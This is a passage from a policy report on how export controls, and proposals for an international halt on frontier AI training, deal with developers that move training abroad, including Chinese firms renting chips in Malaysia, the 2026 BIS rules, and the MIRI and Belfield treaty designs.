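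BIS had advised that the export regulations did not cover this kind of service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note, describes that advice as widely cited. BIS knew about the gap by October 2023, when it asked the public how it should treat cloud services used to train AI, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). In May 2025, BIS began treating the training of a model for a Chinese company as a warning sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), but ordinary commercial training was still allowed.

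National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) identifies three ways a Chinese company could get advanced computing. It could rent it, obtain smuggled chips, or design its own chips and have a foreign factory make them. Only renting moves the computing work to another state. Smuggling brings the chips into China, so the training stays there.

### Computing capacity and training runs abroad

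By the mid-2020s Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips. Dylan Patel, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told ChinaTalk in January 2025 that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. His figure was a spoken estimate, and some of the capacity belonged to Microsoft and Oracle. ByteDance could use its share to recommend videos or run a chatbot as easily as to train a model.

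Reports of actual training are fewer. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with a suitcase of 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer, which the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia with advanced Nvidia chips, and the engineers planned to train a model on them and take it back to China. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. DeepSeek was an exception and still trained in China.

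Other reports concern hardware meant for Chinese customers. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought 32 racks of Nvidia servers with about 2,300 chips for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. A month later, the Financial Times reported that Datasection, a Japanese company, had 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips in an Osaka data centre, most of them for Tencent.

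| Place | Chinese user | Hardware | Reported | Evidence of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Unnamed company | About 300 servers | June 2025 | Engineers brought the data for a run |
| South-East Asia | Alibaba, ByteDance | Not given | November 2025 | Two unnamed people |
| Indonesia | INF Tech | About 2,300 chips | November 2025 | Planned use only |
| Japan | Tencent | Most of 15,000 chips | December 2025 | Capacity only |
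| Malaysia | ByteDance and others | Part of three gigawatts | January 2025 | Capacity only |

The first two rows are the best evidence that training moved, and both rest on what people told reporters. Nobody has publicly tied a particular frontier model to a particular foreign site, but the Osaka hardware would be enough to train one. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 15,000 B200 chips could do the estimated computing behind GPT-5 in about two months.

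The evidence that US controls caused this movement is moderate on the scale used for the spyware cases. Rental deals became extremely common across Asia after Washington restricted Nvidia's sales to China in late 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. But Singapore also stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, which sent builders to Malaysia, and Chinese companies have many customers in the region. Those reasons explain some of the capacity, but they hardly explain why a company would fly its training data out of Beijing in suitcases and take the finished model back.

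The companies moved very little else. They kept their headquarters, most of their engineers and their main markets in China, much as Intellexa's developers apparently stayed in Europe.

### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Megaspeed International is a cloud company in Singapore with subsidiaries in Malaysia and Thailand. In 2022, Nvidia introduced the Chinese company Alibaba to a businesswoman who later became a Megaspeed executive. The plan was for Alibaba to rent Nvidia hardware that a separate company would own, according to the Hindustan Times article, which cites earlier reporting by The Information. The introduction came before the October 2022 export controls, so the controls cannot have been the original reason for the arrangement, but they later made it far more valuable to Alibaba.

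Alibaba handled its side of the business through Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary founded in July 2023. Apex procures computing capacity in South-East Asia for Alibaba, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Yeni Şafak. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent capacity. It is unclear how much of this went to Megaspeed.

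Apex also received collateral for its money. Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company in the Megaspeed group, pledged computer and network equipment to Apex in June 2024, according to corporate records described in The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. The source who described the $4.2 billion said such prepayments are common in the industry, but they still gave a Chinese-owned company a financial claim on foreign computing hardware. If the pledged equipment included advanced chips, Apex would have needed a US licence to take possession of them after a default.

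The US government had tolerated renting for years. Its investigation of Megaspeed, which began in 2024, is about whether the company diverted chips to China, not about renting. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to US authorities. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five affiliated companies to the Entity List. It did so two weeks after news broke of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and the former Megaspeed executive, and ten days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the delay. The department cited a "significant risk" that Apex was, or could become, involved in smuggling. The findings behind this are not publicly known. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to pursue all legal avenues. It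 did not deny in its statement that Apex rented computing.

Analysts disagree about how much the listing restricts. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that the department had left off Footnote 4, which extends a listing to many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. He argued that the listing would therefore have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's AI processors, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* answers that a separate rule already brings advanced AI chips under US control wherever they are made. On that reading, the listing makes it much harder for Megaspeed to get a licence, because BIS now presumes it will refuse one. The missing footnote would matter for weaker foreign-made processors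 and for networking chips.

The Tom's Hardware argument seems stronger for the most advanced chips. But Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing, so the listing came too late to cut off Megaspeed's main supplier, and it does not remove the chips Megaspeed already has. Malaysia's trade ministry may have more effect on those chips. The day after the listing, the ministry announced that it would advise the country's data-centre operators not to provide infrastructure, space or services to the seven companies.

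### How BIS repaired the rules

American policy has both tightened and loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some closed models. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for certain chips going directly to China, under conditions in the Federal Register (2026). A supplier could ship to China and Macau at most half the quantity of a product that it had shipped to American users, and the buyer had to screen remote users. A Chinese company that can lawfully buy suitable chips at home has less reason to rent them in Malaysia.

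The May 2025 announcement had also led some exporters to believe that the 2023 rule no longer applied. BIS corrected this on 31 May 2026 with guidance confirming that a company with a Chinese parent still needs a licence even if the chips are going to Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates (National Law Review, 2026). Genuine data-centre operators that already had such chips could keep using them until further notice. The law on renting chips remained unsettled.

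BIS addressed renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre gives companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or their subsidiaries, access to "more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'". TPP is total processing performance, which the EU's chip list also uses, and aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100 chips are enough to exceed the limit. The Indonesian order for INF Tech would come to almost seven times the limit.

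Whether that limit is low enough depends on what the rule has to prevent. A data centre at the limit, using its chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would need about seven years to do the computing that went into GPT-5, but it could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days.

The rule counts computing across "linked data centers", separate sites that share workloads, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting one training run across several small facilities. It also covers a customer with no Chinese owner that trains models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

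Suppliers have to ask who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. The EU's clause on unlisted surveillance tools works in nearly the opposite way, because a vendor that learns less about its customer may have less to report.

The obligation continues after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission if it later starts using installed chips for a restricted customer. Data centres that already provided a "significant" amount of computing to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS does not define "significant". An operator that ignores the deadline risks losing access to future chips, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS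 Interim Final Rule* (2026).

The data-centre provision does not cover facilities in the United States, so by its terms a Chinese company may still rent computing there. It also exempts computing provided only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify for this exemption. BIS will consider other applications case by case.

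A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The rule also requires licences for the UAE, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities, and BIS reviews those applications with a presumption of approval. These country requirements do not cover Japan, so a site like the one in Osaka comes under the new controls only through its customers.

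| Measure | What brings a sale under it | Main route left open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 controls | Mostly the chip's destination | Buying through a subsidiary abroad |
| 2023 rule | Headquarters of the buyer or its parent | Renting from another company |
| January 2025 rule | Destination, with a worldwide licence requirement | BIS never enforced it |
| May 2026 guidance | Same as the 2023 rule | Renting |
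| November 2026 rule | Data centre's customers; five countries and the UAE | Small rentals; data centres in the United States |

The newest rule may not survive a legal challenge intact. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, and that Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule always applied to chips supplied for a data centre if a Chinese company was to use more than half of the data centre's computing. The earlier advice does not strictly contradict this, since it concerned the rental service, not the sale of chips to the data centre. But for three years companies had good reason to think such deals were lawful, and officials did little to discourage them.

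### Developers that threatened to leave

There is less evidence about developers leaving because of AI regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and that September it announced an office in Dublin. His warning was about serving European customers. OpenAI's main training sites were in the United States, and moving a data centre would not have helped because the Act applies to models on the European market wherever developers train them.

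A similar argument arose in California in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. OpenAI wrote that August that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who had proposed it, replied that it would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. The governor vetoed the bill in September, so OpenAI's warning was never tested. California passed a lighter law, SB 53, a year later, and no leading developer is publicly known to have moved its training because of it.

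In July 2024 Meta said that it would withhold its next models for images and text from the EU because European regulation was unpredictable. It carried out this warning but did not move its training.

The company behind Manus, an AI agent that began in China, came closer to relocation when it moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore in 2025. It built its product largely on other companies' models, so no frontier training moved with it, and access to American investors was probably a stronger motive than any AI rule. Still, the 2023 chip rule depends on where a company is headquartered, and the move shows that an AI company can change that. BIS seems to have expected others to try, because the November 2026 rule also requires suppliers to check for Chinese ownership or control, to catch "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

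### What would be different under a halt

The Chinese companies that trained abroad did not have to fear their own government, which wanted them to have more computing power. They could keep their offices, staff and bank accounts in China while they rented American chips in Malaysia. Their expected cost of being pursued, in the relocation condition, was close to zero, at least until BIS began to act against companies such as Apex. A developer from a state that had joined a halt would be breaking that state's law if the law covered work abroad, and the state could fine it or seize what it left at home. The chip case therefore probably exaggerates how readily developers would leave a state that took part.

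Chinese developers also had less reason to go abroad than developers under a halt would, because they could still train lawfully in China with domestic chips or with Nvidia chips bought before the controls, as DeepSeek did.

The case applies much more directly to a developer whose home state stays outside the halt. If the United States and its allies stopped frontier training and China did not, Chinese companies would again have their government's support and look for chips in third countries. The halting states would then depend on much the same rules BIS has been writing, and on the willingness of states such as Malaysia to help apply them.

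Apex's prepayments also make renting a data centre harder to distinguish from building one. A customer that pays billions of dollars in advance can help a local company finance new capacity without appearing as its owner. A developer that expected a halt could arrange this years before it began, and satellite images of the site would not reveal the future tenant.

The time the repair took is perhaps the most worrying part of the record. BIS asked for comments on cloud training in October 2023 and had a rule in force in November 2026, a little over three years later. That is about a year longer than outsiders with a tenth of the computing power might need to catch up with a halted run.

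## Could a coordinated halt keep training from moving abroad?

BIS closed the gaps in its chip rules one at a time, usually after companies had found them. States negotiating a halt could deal with the known gaps in advance by covering rented chips, foreign subsidiaries and researchers who emigrate. Critics doubt this would be enough, because some states would stay outside the halt and welcome the work. The most detailed draft agreement for a halt acknowledges part of this concern and includes measures meant to address it.

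### The case that a halt would displace training

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* (2023), a commentary from a Washington think tank, objected that an American moratorium "would have no force internationally", because companies and governments elsewhere would keep building. It also argued that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power, unlike uranium, are easy to get and have endless lawful uses.

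The first objection is right about a halt in one country, but it doesn't settle whether a halt that many countries joined would work. The second is less accurate than it once was for the largest training runs, which now need scarce chips and sites that satellites can see, though it still describes much smaller runs fairly well.

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose made more specific predictions about a pause by one or more Western countries. Developers there would secretly train on hardware in countries that had not paused. The researchers least concerned about safety would join foreign companies, many of them working remotely. Governments outside the pause would try to attract AI investment to get ahead, and the pause would become harder to enforce each year as hardware got cheaper. The people doing frontier training could then be less careful than before.

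Chinese companies' use of Malaysian data centres shows that remote training is practical, but not that developers could hide it from their own government. It is harder to judge whether careless researchers would leave first. The spyware vendor Paragon chose democratic customers and stayed in Israel, which fits that idea, but nobody has reported who buys from the Israeli spyware teams in Barcelona.

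Another objection is that if the United States pauses and China does not, China will catch up. This argument appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, and some supporters of a halt accept it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next-closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years, which is close to the 2.1 years that the catch-up calculation gives for outsiders with a tenth of the computing power. Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

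### The Atlantic Council's comparison with spyware

A July 2026 Atlantic Council article argues that policymakers should apply the lessons of the spyware trade to AI. It claims that "vendors simply relocate" when one jurisdiction tightens its controls, and that AI rules naming particular countries and companies are therefore already behind the market.

The article concerns access to American models and the copying of their outputs, not a halt on training. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but the law did not restrict supplying AI services to their subsidiaries. The copying, called distillation, involves training a rival model on a frontier model's outputs. Anthropic told a US Senate committee that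 Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with its Claude model.

The claim that vendors simply relocate is stronger than the evidence for it. *Mythical Beasts*, the research behind the claim, gives no count of relocations. The article's example is QuaDream's sales through Cyprus, but there is only weak evidence that QuaDream sold through Cyprus because of export controls.

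But the warning about subsidiaries doesn't depend on that history, because a company can open an account through a Singapore subsidiary without moving any engineers. The Atlantic Council recommends tracing ownership through the whole chain of resellers and customers, and watching key individuals as well as firms. It also recommends screening American investment abroad and bringing in allies, and it does not recommend abandoning export controls.

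If a halt left existing models on sale, an outsider could also keep distilling them by training a model on their outputs. This would make it cheaper to reach the level AI had reached when the halt began. Distillation would probably help much less with going beyond that level, because there would be no newer model to copy.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their draft treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. Scher's team thinks this could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body would run inspections.

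Member states would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixty-sixth of the compute estimated to have trained GPT-5. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. This limit is meant for open-weight models. Members can't take these back, but they can limit how much people improve them. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve in writing any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

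Suppose the home state of Birch, the invented developer, joins this agreement and Birch wants to train abroad. Within 120 days, the state must find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move them to declared sites that inspectors can visit. Birch can't ship its chips abroad without approval from the technical body, which must approve every transfer and by default refuses those to states outside the agreement.

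Ordering new chips for a foreign site would be no easier, because inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site. Factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If Birch rented a data centre in another member state, inspectors would also check what it ran there.

Birch might then leave its hardware behind and rely on its staff. Each member has to ban research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on training across scattered sites. Members also may not fund, host, teach or otherwise assist such research. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each country would have to stop its own part rather than leave the problem to the others, but this works only if all three are members.

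The agreement would be hardest to enforce against a data centre that already has its chips and is in a state that never joined. Export controls can't take those chips back, so members would have to put pressure on the host state. The draft lists trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. As a last resort, it allows cyber sabotage, seizure of the hardware or military strikes on it.

The draft covers training in a member state because of where it happens, and foreign data centres because of where their chips come from. It is less clear whether the draft covers researchers who emigrate. In an online reply to critics, the MIRI Technical Governance Team says the duties "travel with people and organizations" and wants researchers who move to a non-member to risk arrest. But the draft's ban on research applies to activity within each member's jurisdiction, so each state would have to decide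 in its own law whether that included its citizens abroad, much as Wassenaar members write their own export rules.

Scher and colleagues at the MIRI Technical Governance Team accept much of what critics say about relocation. They warn that a few emigrating researchers could give a foreign programme disproportionate help, and that member states might secretly move forbidden research to non-members. Besides penalties, they propose paid positions in safer research, which would also make former AI developers more expensive for outsiders to hire. As a precedent, they cite a centre founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

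By one estimate, the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Paying all 5,000 a hypothetical salary of $1 million a year would cost $5 billion annually, a sixth of the price of a gigawatt data centre, so money would not be the main obstacle. The small number of staff also makes it possible to track them, but a government would have to be willing to do so. There are no reports that Israel has prosecuted any of the spyware engineers who left.

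A state outside the agreement could keep running the chips it had, try to make more, hire researchers and look for better algorithms. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that a state with little computing power would need many years of research to cancel out the members' advantage. That is plausible for a state with a few thousand chips, but much less plausible for one with a tenth of the members' computing power, unless the ban on research also slowed progress outside the agreement.

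### Costs of the MIRI draft

The ban on research would restrict people who had never trained a dangerous model. A lecturer could break the law by teaching a prohibited method, or a student by publishing an improvement to one. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers from any member state, including some who had left the field, and monitor where they worked. These powers could help a government control scientists it distrusted for other reasons.

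Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", and suggest narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. They mainly argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the world's most powerful technology. This argument is much weaker for anyone who thinks superintelligence is distant. Belrose, by contrast, argues that the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause would themselves raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

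The draft would also give the United States and China unusual freedom. The Executive Council must approve surprise inspections by consensus, and those two states would initially be its only members, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on spies, satellites and informants. The council would also review whether a military strike had been necessary and proportionate, and the state that ordered the strike could apparently veto a finding against itself.

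Member states would agree not to treat one another's justified strikes as provocation, but a non-member, having made no such promise, might well regard the bombing of its data centre as an act of war. Belrose lists the temptation to attack non-members among the likely results of a pause.

### Belfield's chip-supply agreement

An agreement among the few states that supply advanced chips could help keep training from moving abroad, with far less intrusion. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) models his proposal on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose members limit the nuclear material they export to states without international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier training and check whether states applied them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, supplier states would sell large quantities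 of the most advanced chips only to states that passed these checks.

Belfield's plan would start with a register that gave each advanced chip a unique identity and recorded every change of owner. Companies would then keep a chain of custody, and the last recorded holder would be responsible if a chip disappeared, so each holder would have a reason to check the next. Random audits would test the records, and later chips might carry features that confirmed their location or allowed a remote shutdown. As the last step, the suppliers would cut off states that had not joined the agency.

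A certified state could continue frontier training under supervision, so the plan is not a halt. The plan could enforce a halt if the safeguards included a ban on training above a set limit.

Access to chips would depend on their origin and the status of the importing state, so a developer could not improve its access by changing its name, owners or headquarters. Belfield argues that suppliers would not tolerate a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, because it would undercut their own rules. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part, whereas 42 states have to agree on a change to the Wassenaar lists. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three suppliers worldwide, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has six to 59 manufacturers.

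An outsider could still use chips it already had, buy smuggled ones or make its own. Belfield thinks stockpiling would achieve little because new generations soon make old chips uncompetitive, but this is much less true under a halt than in a race. If the leading developers stopped, an outsider with three-year-old chips would no longer be falling behind and could keep training until the chips wore out.

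Events have also weakened his assumption about Chinese production. In 2024 he wrote that a separate supply chain was years if not decades away, but Huawei's output, though far below Nvidia's, may already be enough for frontier training. He thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, which would make China the main outsider.

Smuggling is a problem for any rule that relies on tracking chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check the final user and detect diversion through other countries, but don't provide the means to do either. The register and chain of custody are meant to fill that gap for new chips, but they would be less useful for chips that dealers had already sold several times.

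The political drawback would be a lasting division between states that may have advanced chips and states that may not. Belfield expects resentment from large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and further tension with China. Suppliers could also refuse certification for commercial or diplomatic reasons while claiming to act on safety grounds. An independent agency would make that harder if the suppliers did not control it.

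### Certifying whole jurisdictions

A third design would judge how well a state regulates AI and use trade to reward or punish it. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, call for an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies or AI projects. A state could fail for having rules that were too lax or for not enforcing them. Certified states would ban imports of goods that used AI from uncertified states, and might also stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to those states.

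The scheme resembles the international bodies that check states' rules on aviation, shipping and money laundering. A few large economies could begin it. If they made up most of a foreign carmaker's market, the carmaker would have a strong reason to press its own government to qualify for certification. The full report, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggests that a state might have to adopt both trade bans to be certified, so each new member would increase the pressure on states still outside.

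Like the chip-supply agreement, this would halt frontier training only if the common standards forbade it. Whether the rules applied to a product would depend mainly on which state's AI went into it, so a developer that moved to an uncertified state would lose access to rich markets even if it had no property or staff in them.

The import ban would be hard to define. A customs officer can see that a car contains a driving system, but not that an engineer designed its brakes with help from a foreign model. A ban covering only AI inside the product would miss most of the uses of a general-purpose model. If it also covered AI used anywhere in production, it might apply to nearly everything an uncertified state exported, and certified states could use it to shut out competitors. Poorer states might fail certification only because they lacked trained regulators.

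An uncertified state could also train for its home market, trade with other uncertified states or keep the model for its own use. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which they expect to need different rules. Many national laws leave the same gap. The EU AI Act does not cover systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports similar exclusions across its sample. Under a halt with the same gap, a government could avoid the rules by transferring a forbidden training run to its defence ministry instead of moving it abroad.

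| Proposal | Connecting factors | What a state outside could still do | Main cost or abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Place of training, origin of chips, duties on researchers | Use existing chips, hire researchers, improve algorithms | Monitoring of researchers; force against states that never agreed |
| Belfield | Origin of chips, certification of the importing state | Use older or smuggled chips, make its own | Lasting divide between states with and without chips |
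| Trager and colleagues | State whose AI goes into a product, origin of inputs | Train for military use or its home market | Trade bans on whole economies; protectionism |

### How similar rules worked against spyware vendors

All three designs rely mainly on rules about places and chips, but they would also need rules about firms, people and owners. Governments have tried each of these additional rules against spyware vendors, with uneven results.

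Listing a firm by name was quick, but a group with as many companies as Intellexa could easily get round it. An AI developer with its own gigawatt site could not hide behind a new name, but one that rents computing could, because a small company renting in Malaysia looks much the same whoever is paying it. A list of banned developers would therefore have to be combined with a duty on data centres to identify the real customer, as the November 2026 chip rule requires.

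Rules on individuals had more lasting effects, since sanctions gave some of Intellexa's associates a reason to leave. But American export law did not cover the foreign staff at DarkMatter. A halt that included the United States and China would reduce that problem, because most frontier developers are in those two countries. It still could not forbid citizens of a third country to work in their own country unless that country had joined.

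Ownership was a poor guide to who controlled InReach, and it would be no better for rented data centres. Rules for a halt would have to cover whoever decides how the chips are used, as well as whoever owns them.

Of the controls used against spyware vendors, those based on where technology comes from did the least damage, because vendors could mostly manage without American supplies. The same controls may be the most useful against frontier training, since AI developers can't make their own advanced chips. This advantage depends on chip production staying in a few countries that cooperate. The MIRI draft tries to preserve it by also restricting research on better chips and chipmaking, which is one of the draft's most far-reaching limits on ordinary industry.

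Certifying the laws of Greece or Cyprus would have revealed little, because both had the EU's control list but applied it loosely. Inspectors would have needed to see the licensing files. Trager and colleagues do want certification to take account of enforcement, but a state that profits from hosting developers has good reason to show inspectors its laws and withhold its licensing files.

### When a state wants the training

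A company that moves abroad to escape a halt needs customers, lenders and staff who are willing to travel, and the halting states can threaten all of these. A government that runs the training itself may need none of them, because it can pay for the site from taxes, protect its researchers from extradition and use the model without selling it. Such a government might tolerate sanctions that would ruin Birch.

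Host states also differ in what they want. Some mainly want investment and rent from data centres. They depend on foreign chips and trade, so the halting states could offer them more than an escaping developer could. Malaysia, for example, cooperated quickly after the United States listed Megaspeed. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes giving states that join access to supervised computing and help with their monitoring costs. That could well persuade a state that mainly wants income, but it would appeal much less to a government that wanted the forbidden model for its military.

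Such a government could also join the halt and cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on secret AI projects and potentially billions more to defeat verification. A government could falsify the records inspectors rely on, much as FinFisher's managers allegedly disguised their sale to Turkey.

A state could also join the halt, build up a stock of chips and then leave. Under the MIRI draft, a state that withdrew would give 12 months' notice and spend that time removing or disabling its large groups of chips under supervision. A government leaving in order to train would have little reason to cooperate. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. Another is for members to make the halt harder to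 break by putting important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if their owner withdrew.

The NPT's record is mixed. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty and obtained nuclear weapons, while North Korea signed, withdrew and built them. Still, Scher and colleagues note the common view that more states would probably have nuclear weapons today without the treaty. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites the sanctions on North Korea as a good example of how to deal with a state that defies such an agreement, but the sanctions did not stop the country's weapons programme. By MIRI's reasoning, a single superintelligence built outside the agreement could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so a halt would have to be more effective at prevention than the NPT has been.

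### Where governments stood in late 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. By autumn 2026 both were discussing the dangers more openly, but the steps they had announced fell far short of a halt.

The most prominent calls to slow down came from companies. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary,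 according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Pacing is also a weaker demand than a halt, because training would continue.

President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

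The US government had shown earlier in the year that it could restrict a model quickly. In June, Anthropic suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models under a Commerce Department directive, then restored it on 1 July after the department lifted the restrictions. The Atlantic Council treats the episode as a brief trial of export controls on models. The directive covered who could use the models and did not stop anyone from training.

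On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel resembles the hotlines that Scher and colleagues recommend as preparation for an agreement, years before either country would inspect the other's data centres. However, the two governments that would have to lead a halt were still trying to limit each other's progress in AI. In July, the US Treasury had announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and raised the possibility of sanctions, and in November BIS extended its controls to Chinese companies' use of chips abroad.
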